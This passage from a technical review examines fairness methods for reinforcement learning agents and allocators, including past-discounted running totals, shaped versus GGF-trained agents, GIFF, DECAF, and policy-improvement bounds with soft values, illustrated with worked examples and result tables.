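Running totals cause problems when episodes last thousands of steps. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) simulated ten users competing for two items at each step. Two users nearly always benefit more than the others, so an agent that maximises total benefit keeps choosing them. Kumar and Yeoh trained PPO agents with a reward similar to QFair's that weighted the gain in welfare at 0.9 and the total benefit at 0.1.

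The agent with full running totals learned to be fair in episodes of up to 500 steps. In episodes of 10,000 steps, it was no fairer than an agent without memory.

Their remedy is to let the past fade. Before adding each new reward, the agent multiplies the old total by a factor γₚ below 1:

R_t = γₚ R_{t−1} + r_t.

If no single reward exceeds r_max, the discounted total of past rewards cannot exceed r_max / (1 − γₚ), however long the episode. At γₚ = 0.99, the weight of a past reward halves after about 69 steps. Agents with this memory learned fair behaviour even in the longest episodes. Nash welfare needed only γₚ = 0.9, but maximin needed 0.99, probably because the minimum changes only when the worst-off user receives something.

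Kumar and Yeoh attribute the failure to the growing number of possible totals. They prove that a table with cells of fixed width needs more and more cells as time passes. But a neural network doesn't use such a table, and a simpler explanation is that inputs in the thousands make training unstable. If so, dividing the totals by episode length might also help.

If the GGF weights sum to one, the program can also keep the numbers small by subtracting the smallest total from everybody's total, because changing all totals by the same amount leaves every gain unchanged. The resulting numbers stay small as long as the shaped policy is reasonably fair. Alamdari and colleagues used this kind of memory in their lending task, where only the gap between the groups counted.

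Fading also changes the agent's objective. The gains now add up to the welfare of the faded totals, in which a reward from 500 steps ago counts for less than 1% of its original value. The agent may never compensate a user it neglected early on. Kumar and Yeoh defend this with a case where it seems right. Alice is the only user for ten steps, and then Bob joins. With full memory, the agent gives Bob everything until he catches up, which penalises Alice for arriving first.

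### Agents trained on GGF from the start

Siddique and colleagues compare the shaped agents with GGF-DQN, GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C, which follow the 2020 paper and learn to maximise GGF during training.

For each action, GGF-DQN predicts a vector of each user's future return, and it selects the action whose vector has the highest GGF. GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C estimate what each user receives over an episode and rank the users by that amount. They then train the policy to maximize a weighted sum of the users' returns, with the largest weight on the user who currently receives the least. The users' weights change if the ranking changes during training.

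None of these agents has the running total as an input. In the example with totals of (10, 2), GGF-DQN would compare future returns of (1, 0) and (0, 1). These have the same GGF, so it would not favor the second user. When a shaped agent does better than its GGF-trained counterpart, the cause may therefore be the memory rather than the reweighting.

The tuning also favoured the shaped agents. Siddique and colleagues tuned the base agents with an automatic search, but for the GGF agents they reused settings from the 2020 paper's experiments on species conservation, traffic lights and a data centre. Those experiments did not include Four Room or Harvest-Regrow, two of the three new test environments.

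### Otters and abalone

Shaping did best in the environment with two species. The agent manages endangered populations of sea otters and northern abalone, which the otters eat. It can introduce otters, control their numbers, enforce measures against abalone poaching, combine the last two at half strength, or do nothing. The simulation, which Siddique and colleagues (2020) adapted from a conservation study, also includes oil spills and tracks abalone in ten age groups. The reward vector contains a scaled density for each species.

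Over 20 training runs per algorithm, the ordinary agents let one species dominate. The shaped agents had the lowest CVs and the highest minimum populations, and their total reward remained competitive. Shaped DQN had a much lower CV and higher welfare than GGF-DQN. Siddique and colleagues show these results only in plots, so exact figures are unavailable.

This environment suits the method. Every management action is available at every step, so even an action that the base policy never takes makes up 2% of the critic's data, or about 10,000 of 500,000 steps. Because there are only two species, any shift away from the dominant one also helps the worst-off.

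### Four Room

In Four Room, the agent moves through a 13-by-13-cell maze and collects three kinds of resource. Green and blue items always give one unit, while red ones sometimes give nothing. The GGF uses weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, which halve at each rank as in the 2020 experiments. Siddique and colleagues trained each algorithm ten times. In the table, the return for the middle resource is the total return minus the returns for the other two.

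| Agent | Worst-off | Middle | Best-off | Total | CV | GGF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.03 | 27.38 | 262.56 | 289.97 | 0.87 | 45.3 |
| Shaped PPO | 0.22 | 88.14 | 208.13 | 296.49 | 0.64 | 55.0 |
| GGF-PPO | 57.05 | 77.13 | 145.96 | 280.14 | 0.29 | 75.5 |
| A2C | 0.18 | 80.54 | 200.50 | 281.22 | 0.66 | 51.8 |
| Shaped A2C | 0.33 | 98.93 | 169.89 | 269.15 | 0.57 | 52.7 |
| GGF-A2C | 2.79 | 107.72 | 146.70 | 257.21 | 0.51 | 53.3 |
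| DQN | 0.31 | 54.90 | 231.21 | 286.42 | 0.75 | 48.9 |
| Shaped DQN | 0.25 | 103.12 | 184.06 | 287.43 | 0.58 | 55.9 |
| GGF-DQN | 0.24 | 71.64 | 213.89 | 285.77 | 0.67 | 51.2 |

These CVs are smaller than the usual formula gives. The returns of the GGF-PPO agent have a standard deviation of 0.41 times their mean, but the reported CV is 0.29, which equals 0.41/√2. In general, dividing by √(N − 1) for N objectives gives a scale on which 1 means that one objective gets everything, and doing so roughly reproduces the CVs in the other rows too.

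Shaping lowered the CV for all three algorithms, but almost entirely by narrowing the gap between the two better-off resources. With PPO, the middle resource rose by about 61 units and the worst-off by 0.19. With DQN, the worst-off fell slightly. Only GGF-PPO collected a substantial amount of the worst-off resource. GGF-A2C averaged 2.79 with a standard deviation of 10.74, so its average probably comes from one or two of the ten runs.

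Shaped PPO closed about a third of the gap in GGF between PPO and GGF-PPO. Shaped DQN beat GGF-DQN on every measure except the total variation between runs, though the worst-off resource was close to zero for both. Shaped A2C gained less than one point of GGF and lost 12 units of total reward.

The training data may explain why the worst-off resource gained so little. If the base agent practically never chooses to leave its usual route, a particular move off the route happens only at random, on one step in 40. Three such moves in a row then occur about eight times in 500,000 steps, and five in a row practically never, so the critic learns very little about resources far from the route. The critic also scores each action as if the agent returned to the base policy afterwards, so the first step of a long detour gets almost no credit.

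### Harvest-Regrow

In the last environment, the harvest task, an agent moves around a 10 by 10 grid with patches of apples, melons, berries and wheat. Melons are valuable but grow back slowly, wheat has little value but grows back quickly, and berries have an uncertain yield. Siddique and colleagues trained each algorithm five times. The returns for the two middle crops again come from subtraction.

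| Agent | Worst crop | Two middle crops together | Best crop | Total | CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.01 | 0.16 | 700.15 | 700.32 | 0.9997 |
| Shaped PPO | 0.03 | 80.57 | 723.54 | 804.14 | 0.8797 |
| GGF-PPO | 52.12 | 227.54 | 203.46 | 483.12 | 0.2783 |
| A2C | 0.01 | 0.20 | 599.59 | 599.80 | 0.9995 |
| Shaped A2C | 0.02 | 69.76 | 625.19 | 694.97 | 0.9194 |
| GGF-A2C | 0.00 | 0.17 | 613.33 | 613.50 | 0.9996 |
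| DQN | 0.09 | 24.19 | 505.61 | 529.89 | 0.9461 |
| Shaped DQN | 0.22 | 65.09 | 573.61 | 638.92 | 0.9267 |
| GGF-DQN | 0.05 | 60.23 | 558.65 | 618.93 | 0.8730 |

The scaled CV also fits most of these rows. But for shaped A2C and shaped DQN, the average returns imply a CV of at most 0.87, while the reported values are 0.92 and 0.93. Siddique and colleagues may have averaged the CVs of individual episodes, which would give higher figures if the harvest of the middle crops varied between episodes.

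Shaping again did little for the worst-off crop. Adding it to PPO raised that crop from 0.01 to 0.03, compared with 52.12 for GGF-PPO, so there was practically no benefit by the maximin criterion. The two middle crops gained about 80 units combined, and the best crop gained 23. With weights that halve at each rank, GGF rises from about 47 for PPO to between 59 and 64 for shaped PPO, depending on how the total for the middle crops is split between them. GGF-PPO reaches at least 79.

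GGF-PPO achieved this with a total 31% below PPO's, while shaped PPO's total was 15% above PPO's. No adjustment can raise the total of a policy that already earns the maximum, so the base agents must have left reward uncollected. Perhaps they stayed at one patch when they could have visited others while it grew back. Siddique and colleagues take the higher totals as a sign that shaping improves fairness without sacrificing efficiency, but an operator with a better-trained agent should expect fairness to lower the total, as it does for the van.

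Part of the increase may also come from the agent choosing its actions less rigidly, regardless of the scores. An agent stuck at one patch could benefit from almost any disturbance. Mujtaba and colleagues tested for such effects by reversing the sign of their scores, but the QFair experiments did not include runs with reversed or random scores.

Shaping clearly beat training on GGF only with A2C. GGF-A2C gave practically everything to one crop, as ordinary A2C did, so it seems to have learned nothing about fairness, possibly because of the borrowed settings. Shaped DQN collected more in total than GGF-DQN and more of the worst crop, but its CV was higher.

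Siddique and colleagues conclude that in this environment their agents match the welfare of the GGF agents "while maintaining lower inequality". Their table supports the claim of lower inequality only for A2C. An abstract on Siddique's website makes the stronger claim that inference-time compute alone is sufficient to satisfy fairness objectives, although the method also needs a critic that trains for 500,000 steps. The published abstract instead claims a substantial improvement, which fits the species results much better than the harvest results.

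## Fairness scores from existing value estimates when many agents share resources

QFair needs a newly trained critic, but when many agents compete for the same resources, the operator may already have the value estimates needed for a fairness score. A taxi platform, for example, may have a model that estimates what each trip is worth to each driver. Kumar and Yeoh's (2026) method GIFF, from *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation*, computes fairness scores from such estimates without training anything new.

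### A central allocator

GIFF is for systems in which a central program, the allocator, assigns resources to agents. In each round, every agent reports an action value, or Q-value, for each of its options, including taking nothing. The allocator then picks one option for each agent to maximize the sum of the Q-values without exceeding the supply of any resource. This assignment problem is generally an integer linear program, but if each agent can take only one item, the Hungarian algorithm solves it quickly even for large numbers of agents.

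Each Q-value estimates only the agent's own long-term payoff. An agent that gains a little more than the others from every resource can therefore win every round, just as Ana gets every hour of the van.

### The fairness gain and its correction

Let R be the vector of running totals and F a fairness function, such as α-fairness, GGF or the negative of the variance. The fairness gain of giving option a to agent i is

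ΔF(i, a) = F(R with Q(i, a) added to agent i's total) − F(R).

QFair leaves later effects to its critic. GIFF has no critic, so Q stands in for the future payoff.

The fairness gain treats each agent separately, so it ignores how much somebody else could have benefited from the same resource. GIFF corrects for this by subtracting the average gain if another agent had received it:

A(i, a) = ΔF(i, a) − average of ΔF(j, a) over the other agents j that could take a.

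A is usually negative for an agent that is already well off. GIFF multiplies it by the difference between the option's Q-value and that of the agent's worst option:

C(i, a) = A(i, a) × [Q(i, a) − lowest Q among agent i's options].

In the assignment problem, the following weighted sum then replaces Q(i, a):

(1 − β) Q(i, a) + β [ΔF(i, a) + δ C(i, a)].

The fairness weight β lies between 0 and 1, and δ sets the size of the correction. Kumar and Yeoh report good results with δ below 0.5, although the best value depends on the task and the fairness function.

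The correction takes the most computation because it compares every agent with all its rivals. With 1,000 agents and ten options each, it could take about ten million comparisons per round. In the preprint of the same paper, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) suggest a shortcut in which each agent assumes that its rivals value an option as much as it does. Each agent then needs only its own Q-values and the running totals.

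### One round by hand

Suppose two drivers, Carla and Dev, compete for one trip. Carla has earned 10 so far and Dev 4. The trip is worth 3 to Carla, who is closer, and 2 to Dev, and waiting is worth nothing to either. With GGF weights of 2/3 on the lower total and 1/3 on the higher, the current totals score 6.

If Carla gets the trip, the totals are (13, 4), which have a fairness score of 7, so her fairness gain is 1. If Dev gets it, the totals are (10, 6), which have a score of 7.33, for a gain of 1.33. Carla's gain is 0.33 below Dev's, so her correction is −0.33 × 3 = −1. Dev's correction is 0.33 × 2 = 0.67.

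| Driver | Q | Fairness gain | Correction | Value at β = 0.6, δ = 0 | Value at β = 0.6, δ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Dev | 2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.60 | 1.72 |

The original Q-values give the trip to Carla. The fairness gain alone changes this only if β is above 0.75, so Carla still gets the trip at β = 0.6. With the correction at δ = 0.3, the trip goes to Dev once β is above about 0.55.

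### Adjusting values instead of probabilities

GIFF adjusts the values an optimiser uses, not action probabilities. The allocator always picks the assignment with the highest total, so there is no base probability to multiply and no KL divergence to limit. The outcome changes only when β crosses a threshold, such as 0.55 in the example.

The two approaches still have a lot in common. Both leave the learned model frozen and add a score at the moment of choice, and GIFF uses running totals as QFair does. Dividing every GIFF value by 1 − β doesn't change which assignment wins, and it gives

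Q + λ × score, with λ = β / (1 − β).

Adding this term is closer to action biasing than to exponential reweighting, because GIFF's allocator takes the best assignment. If the allocator instead drew assignments at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(total Q), adding the term would exponentially reweight whole assignments.

### Two theorems

Let S be the sum of the fairness gains of all the options in an assignment, without the correction. Adding up separate gains is much easier than working out the fairness of every possible assignment, but it ignores how the gains interact. The first theorem says that S never overstates the improvement. If y is the vector of what the agents receive, then

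F(R + y) − F(R) ≥ S

for α-fairness, GGF, maximin and the negative of the variance.

The reason is that a gain to one agent counts for at least as much when others gain too. Under GGF, an agent's rank can only stay the same or drop when others receive something, so its own gain gets the same weight or a larger one. Under maximin, raising one of two agents tied for last place achieves nothing, while raising both lifts the minimum. For α-fairness the two sides are equal, because the function adds up a separate term for each agent. (The preprint's proof for GGF contains a reversed inequality, but the argument from ranks gives the same result.)

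Kumar and Yeoh call S a safe proxy for the true improvement, but because it is a lower bound, it can lead the allocator to reject allocations that wouldn't reduce fairness. Suppose two drivers both have 5, and each could take a trip worth 2. Serving both keeps the variance at zero, but each trip on its own would raise it to 1, so S is −2 for serving both and 0 for leaving both idle. Without the correction, GIFF leaves them idle at any β above 2/3, even though serving both would be just as fair.

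The second theorem says that S never falls as β rises. Let U be the total of the Q-values, and suppose the allocator picks assignment A₁ at strength λ₁ and A₂ at a higher strength λ₂. Each is the best at its own strength, so

U(A₁) + λ₁S(A₁) ≥ U(A₂) + λ₁S(A₂) and U(A₂) + λ₂S(A₂) ≥ U(A₁) + λ₂S(A₁).

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(S(A₂) − S(A₁)) ≥ 0, so S(A₂) is at least S(A₁).

This covers a single round with fixed running totals and a fixed set of assignments. It also concerns S, not the resulting fairness. The two are the same with α-fairness, but with the other functions, fairness is certain to rise only if the increase in S is larger than the amount by which S understated the improvement under the old assignment.

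### What the theorems assume

The first theorem requires that nobody's total ever falls. This is reasonable for accumulated earnings but not for averages, such as a neighbourhood's service rate, which drops whenever a request from that neighbourhood goes unserved.

For either theorem to apply to actual fairness, the Q-values must also predict exactly what each agent will receive. An error can make the correction favour the wrong agent. If the model overestimates the trip's value to Carla as 5 instead of 3, her fairness gain becomes 1.67, which is higher than Dev's 1.33, so the correction favours her even though she is already ahead.

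This assumption requires the payoff to arrive in the current round, so even perfect long-term estimates don't satisfy it. Kumar and Yeoh acknowledge the simplification and argue that if the estimates are accurate, the improvement still comes later. That is too optimistic, because the fairness gain adds all of an agent's future payoff to its own total but leaves every other agent's total unchanged.

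Suppose Carla and Dev each expect to earn another 30 today if they wait. The trip would raise this to 33 for Carla and to 32 for Dev. To compute Dev's gain, GIFF compares his 4 plus the 30 or 32 he expects to earn with Carla's present 10, so he appears to be far ahead and his extra 2 gets the smaller weight. The fairness gains add up to 23 if Carla gets the trip and 22.67 if Dev does. Without the correction, Carla gets the trip at every β, including 1.

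The correction fixes this case by giving Dev the trip again at β = 0.6 and δ = 0.3. But S then falls from 23 to 22.67 as β rises from 0 to 0.6, so the second theorem doesn't hold with the correction.

### 1,000 vehicles in Manhattan

GIFF grew out of an earlier method for ridesharing. Kumar, Vorobeychik and Yeoh (2023), in *Using Simple Incentives to Improve Two-Sided Fairness in Ridesharing Systems*, add a bonus to the scores that the allocator uses to match vehicles with passengers. For a driver, the adjusted score is

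score + λ × (average income − this driver's income) × value of the trip.

Drivers below the average get a bonus, and drivers above it get a penalty. For passengers, the method compares how often the platform has served each pair of pick-up and drop-off neighbourhoods. A clipped variant, SI(+), keeps only the bonuses.

In simulations of a full day in Manhattan with 1,000 vehicles and real taxi requests, Simple Incentives made several matching algorithms fairer while keeping at least 95% of their original service rate, the share of requests served. It failed to help drivers in one case, where each vehicle chose for itself without a central allocator. The bonus scales all of a driver's options by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking and only affects assignments when an allocator compares scores across drivers.

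Fairness sometimes improved without lowering the service rate. Kumar and colleagues tried 175 combinations of passenger and driver settings, and fifteen, all with small weights, beat the unadjusted system on the service rate and all four fairness measures. SI(+) also gave better trade-offs than a method that requires training a new model for every fairness weight.

Kumar and Yeoh then compared GIFF with Simple Incentives on the same map and fleet, using requests from 8 a.m. to noon. Both methods started from the same trained Q-values and aimed to reduce variance. For passengers, GIFF beat ordinary Simple Incentives, but the clipped version, SI(+), did slightly better than GIFF. Applying the same clipping to GIFF closed this gap.

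For drivers, GIFF had the better trade-off and kept reducing the variance in trips as its weight rose. SI(+) improved fairness at low weights, but at high weights the drivers' trips were less equal than with no adjustment. In the 2023 tests, however, SI(+) outperformed the unclipped version for drivers too. Those tests covered 24 hours and measured fairness by the lowest income and the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality.

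The formulas suggest a reason for GIFF's stability. With n drivers, the fairness gain for variance when a driver receives y is

(2y/n) × (average − this driver's total) − y² (n − 1)/n².

The first term has the same form as the Simple Incentives bonus. The second is a penalty that grows with the square of y, so it discourages options that would lift a driver from just below the average to far above it. SI(+) has neither this penalty nor the one for drivers who are already ahead, so at a high weight it may push drivers past the average without correcting the overshoot.

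A lower variance can also be misleading. If two drivers get 20 and 10 trips, the variance is 25. Halving both drivers' trips lowers it to 6.25, although one driver still gets twice as many trips as the other. The comparison therefore has to include the service rate.

### Homelessness prevention

GIFF doesn't need a reinforcement learning agent as long as some model supplies values. To show this, Kumar and Yeoh used records of 13,940 households that had sought help with homelessness. For each household, a statistical model had estimated the probability of becoming homeless again after each of four interventions. The number of places matched the historical record:

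| Intervention | Places |
|---|---|
| Homelessness prevention | 6,202 |
| Emergency shelter | 4,441 |
| Transitional housing | 2,451 |
| Rapid re-housing | 846 |

Every 30 days, the allocator assigned the households that had arrived in that period to interventions. The number of places was proportional to the number of arrivals. The value of an intervention was the negative of the estimated probability. Fairness was the negative of the Gini coefficient of the groups' average probabilities.

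Each of the 38 runs grouped households by a different feature, such as race, gender, family size or disability. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini coefficient by 60%. It did better on average than SI-X, an adaptation of Simple Incentives that Kumar and Yeoh built for this test. When GIFF did worse than SI-X, the gap was usually small, but SI-X sometimes trailed GIFF by more than 40 percentage points.

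The advantage over SI-X is weaker evidence than the ridesharing comparison, because nobody had proposed SI-X for this task before. The evaluation also uses the same estimated probabilities as the allocation. If the model overestimated how well rapid re-housing works for large families, for instance, the error would affect both the assignments and the reported fairness.

When the Gini coefficient measures a harm, it can also fall while everybody becomes worse off. For example, if two groups have re-entry probabilities of 0.2 and 0.4 and both rise by 0.2, the coefficient falls by 40%. Kumar and Yeoh therefore report the reduction in the coefficient alongside a price of fairness, which is the total re-entry probability with the adjustment divided by the total without it. In the example, this ratio would be 1.67 if the groups were of equal size.

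The first theorem doesn't cover this experiment. It doesn't involve the Gini coefficient, and a group's average probability can fall as well as rise.

### Four agents and one job

The third experiment shows what the correction is for. Four agents share one job for 100 steps, and whoever holds it earns 1 per step. The holder must leave to hand over the job, and nobody earns anything during that step.

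If one agent keeps the job throughout, the total is 100 and the others get nothing. Handing it over after every step of work is fair but wastes half the time, for a total of 50. The best fair plan has only three handovers, which leaves 97 steps of work, enough for each agent to do 24, for a total of 96.

Under α-fairness or GGF, extra income for the holder always raises the score, even if the holder is far ahead. Leaving has a fairness gain of zero, so without the correction the holder never leaves, even at β = 1. The correction can make staying worse than leaving. Suppose fairness is log welfare and Q is just the next step's reward. The holder has 20 and the others have 1 each. Staying one more step gains the holder log(21/20), about 0.05, while each of the others would gain log 2, about 0.69. At δ = 0.1, the corrected score for staying is 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.64, or about −0.02, so at β = 1 the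 holder leaves.

The same calculation shows that the larger δ is, the smaller the lead the holder needs before leaving is better. Handovers are therefore rare when δ is small, but when it is large the agents waste steps on constant turn-taking.

In the experiment, log welfare gave nearly the best fair result at a δ of about 0.1. With GGF, the correction's effect became noticeable at about 0.3. High values of both β and δ led to simple turn-taking.

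Kumar and Yeoh stress that GIFF's allocator finds this long-term plan without knowing how long the episode lasts. But they chose β and δ by comparing many combinations on 100-step episodes, so episode length influenced the settings. An operator with longer or shorter episodes would probably have to search again.

### Learning fairness during training

*DECAF* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2025) uses the same kind of allocator but trains the fairness estimates. After each round, the method divides the change in fairness among the agents as a reward. A network can then learn an option's long-term effect on fairness, so the method no longer has to approximate that effect with Q. A later version, *Learning Fairness in Multi-agent Systems with Distributed-Evaluation, Centralized-Allocation* (Kumar and Yeoh, 2026), also adds information about the running totals to the state.

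DECAF has three variants. Joint optimisation trains one network on a weighted sum of reward and fairness, so each weight needs its own network. Split optimisation trains separate networks for reward and fairness, so the operator can change the weight after training. Fair-only optimisation freezes an existing reward model and trains only the fairness network, so setting the fairness weight to zero restores the original behaviour. This variant is the closest of the three to QFair.

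On the task with four agents and one job, all three came close to the best fair plan. Kumar and Yeoh adapted FEN and SOTO, two earlier methods for training fair agents, to work with limited resources.

| Method | Total | Lowest individual total |
|---|---|---|
| DECAF, joint | 96.3 | 21.8 |
| DECAF, split | 95.8 | 22.2 |
| DECAF, fair-only | 96.0 | 22.7 |
| SOTO, trained on GGF | 90.9 | 10.6 |
| FEN | 99.9 | 0 |

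GIFF can also reach about 96 here without training, but only after a search over two settings. The GIFF experiments don't include DECAF, so it is unclear which would do better on a harder task. In these small tests, training a DECAF model took only half an hour to two hours on one processor.

A harder version of the job task, in which agents must walk across a grid to reach the job, shows the risk of relying on a frozen reward model. The joint and split variants earned totals of 88.4 and 88.6, but the fair-only variant earned 61.7, and its worst-off agent also received less. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that a large fairness weight leads the agents into situations that were rare in the frozen model's training data, where its estimates are poor. GIFF may be even more vulnerable because it computes the fairness score from the same frozen estimates.

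## What one round of reweighting can guarantee

QFair and GIFF both score an action using estimates of what happens if the agent takes it and then follows the base policy. But the shaped policy also adjusts later decisions, which changes both the situations the agent encounters and the value of each action.

Suppose an agent first decides whether to settle or continue. Settling ends the episode with welfare 0.5. Continuing leads to a second decision, where a good action gives welfare 1 and a bad one gives 0. The base policy settles half the time, and when it continues, it picks the good action 10% of the time. Its expected welfare is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3.

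Under the base policy, settling is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.1. Exponential reweighting with these scores and λ = 10 cuts the probability of continuing from 0.5 to 0.018. It also raises the probability of taking the good action after continuing from 0.1 to 0.9996, so continuing is now worth almost 1. But the agent rarely continues, because the score for continuing was calculated under the base policy, which takes the good action with probability only 0.1. Expected welfare therefore rises only to 0.51.

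### The performance difference lemma

The performance difference lemma gives the exact change in welfare. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, take it from earlier work by Kakade and Langford. For an episode of T steps without discounting, it reads

W(π') − W(π0) = E_π'[ A(s₁, a₁) + … + A(s_T, a_T) ],

where W is expected welfare and A is the advantage under the base policy, the action value minus the average value of the state. The state here includes the running total.

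The proof is another telescoping sum. On average, an advantage equals the gain in welfare at that step, plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Summing over an episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total gain minus W(π0), the value of the starting state.

In the example, settling has an advantage of 0.2 and continuing has an advantage of −0.2. At the later decision, the good action has an advantage of 0.9 and the bad one has an advantage of −0.1. An agent that always continues and then picks the good action collects −0.2 + 0.9 = 0.7, which raises welfare from 0.3 to 1.

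The lemma averages over the states that π' visits, but the derivation of exponential reweighting averages over the states that π0 visits. The resulting surrogate objective can be far off. The base policy reaches the later decision in half of its episodes, so the surrogate counts half of the improvement there and predicts a welfare of 0.94. The shaped policy reaches that decision in only 1.8% of its episodes, so the true welfare is 0.51.

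In experiments on frozen robot controllers, Hossain and colleagues scored each steered agent both offline, using a learned critic on recorded states, and by running it in a simulator. For a walking robot with speed as its new goal, the offline score rose by 13%, but in the simulator even the best steered version scored 2,030 points below the frozen agent. Critic error probably contributed, but an offline score also cannot reflect falls in states missing from the recordings.

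### With exact scores, welfare cannot fall

One round of reweighting with exact scores still never lowers expected welfare. The average advantage in any state is zero under π0. Exponential reweighting moves probability towards actions with higher scores, so the average advantage under π' is at least zero in every state. By the lemma, the change in welfare is then also at least zero. This holds at any strength, even if λ differs between states, so it also holds with standardised scores.

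The guarantee covers only what the scores measure, which for QFair is expected welfare, E[φ(R)]. The total reward can fall, and so can the welfare of expected returns. The scores must also account for the running total. The score without memory ignores it, which is why it could send the van to Ben for all ten hours. Even a perfectly trained QFair critic would not quite meet the condition, because it estimates values for the data-collecting policy, which makes 10% of its choices at random.

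### The trust-region bound

Siddique and colleagues (2026) defend their surrogate with a different result, the lower bound that Schulman and colleagues proved. In the notation used here, it is

W(π') ≥ L(π') − C × max KL(π0 ‖ π'), with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)².

L is the welfare that the surrogate predicts, the maximum is over all states, and A_max is the largest absolute advantage. If the right-hand side is above W(π0), welfare is certain to improve.

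The bound requires exact advantages, a discount factor γ below 1, and a limit on the KL divergence in every state. This divergence is the reverse of the one that reweighting limits, but *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for either direction.

A bigger problem is the size of C, which is 39,600 when γ = 0.99 and advantages are at most 1. For small λ, the predicted gain grows in proportion to λ and the KL divergence in proportion to λ². If the scores vary equally in all states, the bound therefore guarantees an improvement only for λ below about 0.005. When two scores differ by one point, λ = 0.005 raises a probability of 0.1 to 0.1005. The main theory behind QFair has no discounting, and C grows without limit as γ approaches 1. In a version of the bound for episodes of T steps, the constant grows with T².

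Schulman and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty would allow only very small steps. They replace it first with a limit on the largest KL divergence, and then with a limit on the average KL divergence, which they call a "heuristic approximation". The limit on the average worked about as well in their experiments. But their algorithm makes many small changes and collects new data after each one, whereas reweighting makes one change and keeps the old scores.

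The average can also be small when the change in one state is large. Suppose the base policy reaches some state once in a thousand episodes, and reweighting changes the action probabilities there by a KL divergence of 2.3. This adds only 0.0023 to the average, even if the shaped policy reaches that state in every episode.

Later work does cover average limits. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows that a limit on the average KL divergence also limits the average share of probability that moves, and *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) uses this to cap the worst possible loss. With a KL limit of 0.01, γ = 0.99 and an expected advantage of up to 1 in some state, the cap is about 1,400. If an agent can gain at most 1 per step, its total discounted welfare can't exceed 100, so the cap doesn't exclude any possible loss. An operator who uses a large λ therefore gets no useful guarantee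 from these bounds and has to rely on the accuracy of the scores.

### Scores that anticipate later reweighting

Siddique and colleagues describe their method as one step of policy improvement. It is not the best policy near π0, because the scores ignore the reweighting of later decisions. To find the best one, subtract a price of 1/λ for each unit of KL divergence in the states that π' visits:

maximise E_π'[ sum over steps of (gain − (1/λ) KL(π' ‖ π0)) ].

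At the last decision, this is the single-state problem, so the solution is π0 exp(λf) / Z, with f as the score. Then log(π'/π0) equals λf − log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels the scores and leaves (1/λ) log Z, the most that the agent can achieve from that state after paying for the KL divergence. This is the soft value of the state. One decision earlier, the score of an action is its gain plus the expected soft value of the next state, and the same step applies again. Working backwards gives

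- Q*(s, a) = gain(s, a) + E[V*(s')]
- V*(s) = (1/λ) log Σ π0(a | s) exp(λ Q*(s, a)), summed over the actions
- π*(a | s) proportional to π0(a | s) exp(λ Q*(s, a)).

The soft value lies between the average score under π0, which it approaches for small λ, and the highest score, which it approaches for large λ. In the example, the soft value of the later decision at λ = 10 is log(0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9) / 10, or 0.77. That is more than the 0.5 from settling, so the agent now continues with probability 0.94.

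| Scores | λ | Probability of continuing | Good action after continuing | Expected welfare | Total KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Base policy's values | 10 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Soft values | 10 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 2.61 |
| Soft values | 3.7 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.63 |

At λ = 10, the agent with soft values also moves further from the base policy, so the comparison is not quite fair. In the last row, which corrects for this, the agent with soft values has slightly less KL divergence than the agent that uses the base policy's values, but still reaches a welfare of 0.64, compared with 0.51 for the other.

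A second round of ordinary reweighting would also help. If the operator runs the shaped policy, measures its values and uses them to reweight it at λ = 10, the probability of continuing rises to 0.73 and welfare to 0.87. But this requires a new critic and new data from the deployed agent.

One round is enough when the base policy's later decisions don't distort the ranking of the earlier ones. In the van example, exact scores from π0 and a very large λ already led to (12, 12), the best possible day. One round fails on long detours, because the first step helps only if the agent also takes the later steps.

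### Guided decoding of language models

Researchers who steer frozen language models have faced the same choice of scores. A language model writes text one piece at a time, so its state is the text so far and its action is the next piece. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) trains a value function to score unfinished texts and connects it with KL-regularised reinforcement learning.

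In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that this method generally misses the best policy because it uses the frozen model's own values, without the KL term. Their method learns soft values instead. On a set of school mathematics problems, it was more accurate than earlier value-based methods and had a smaller KL divergence. The scorer can also be much smaller than the model, since one with a billion parameters improved a model with 70 billion.

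In another test, several paths lead away from a central point, and the model has to write out the path to a given goal. Ordinary training teaches it to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with five paths it would be right a fifth of the time. Q♯ came close to perfect accuracy. Controlled decoding did about as well, probably because the frozen model follows any path correctly once it has started, so its own values already identify the right first step. Two methods that retrained the model never did better than chance, so steering a frozen model can sometimes correct errors that retraining does not.

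The mathematics results don't isolate the effect of soft values. Q♯ also learns the whole distribution of outcomes instead of the average, and it collects fresh data with the steered model, whereas the older methods learn from a fixed dataset.

Soft values become simple to learn when actions have certain consequences, as in writing text. Zhou and colleagues use the formula

Q*(s, a) = (1/λ) log E_π0[ exp(λ × remaining total) ],

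where the average runs over episodes in which the base policy finishes the task after action a. An operator could use it to train a welfare critic on base-policy recordings, labelling each step with the welfare still to come. Because Zhou and colleagues learn the distribution of that total, a single network serves a range of strengths.

The formula gives too high a score when outcomes depend partly on chance. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of producing a welfare of 1 and otherwise produces 0. At λ = 10 the formula gives 0.77, as if the agent could choose the lucky outcome, while the correct score is 0.1. The van's jobs would avoid this problem, but the species task, with its oil spills, and the harvest task, with its uncertain berry yields, would not. Rare successes also dominate the average of the exponentials, so the estimate is unreliable if the recordings contain few of them. To reduce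 this problem, Zhou and colleagues let the steered model start each text and the frozen model finish it.

### FairDICE

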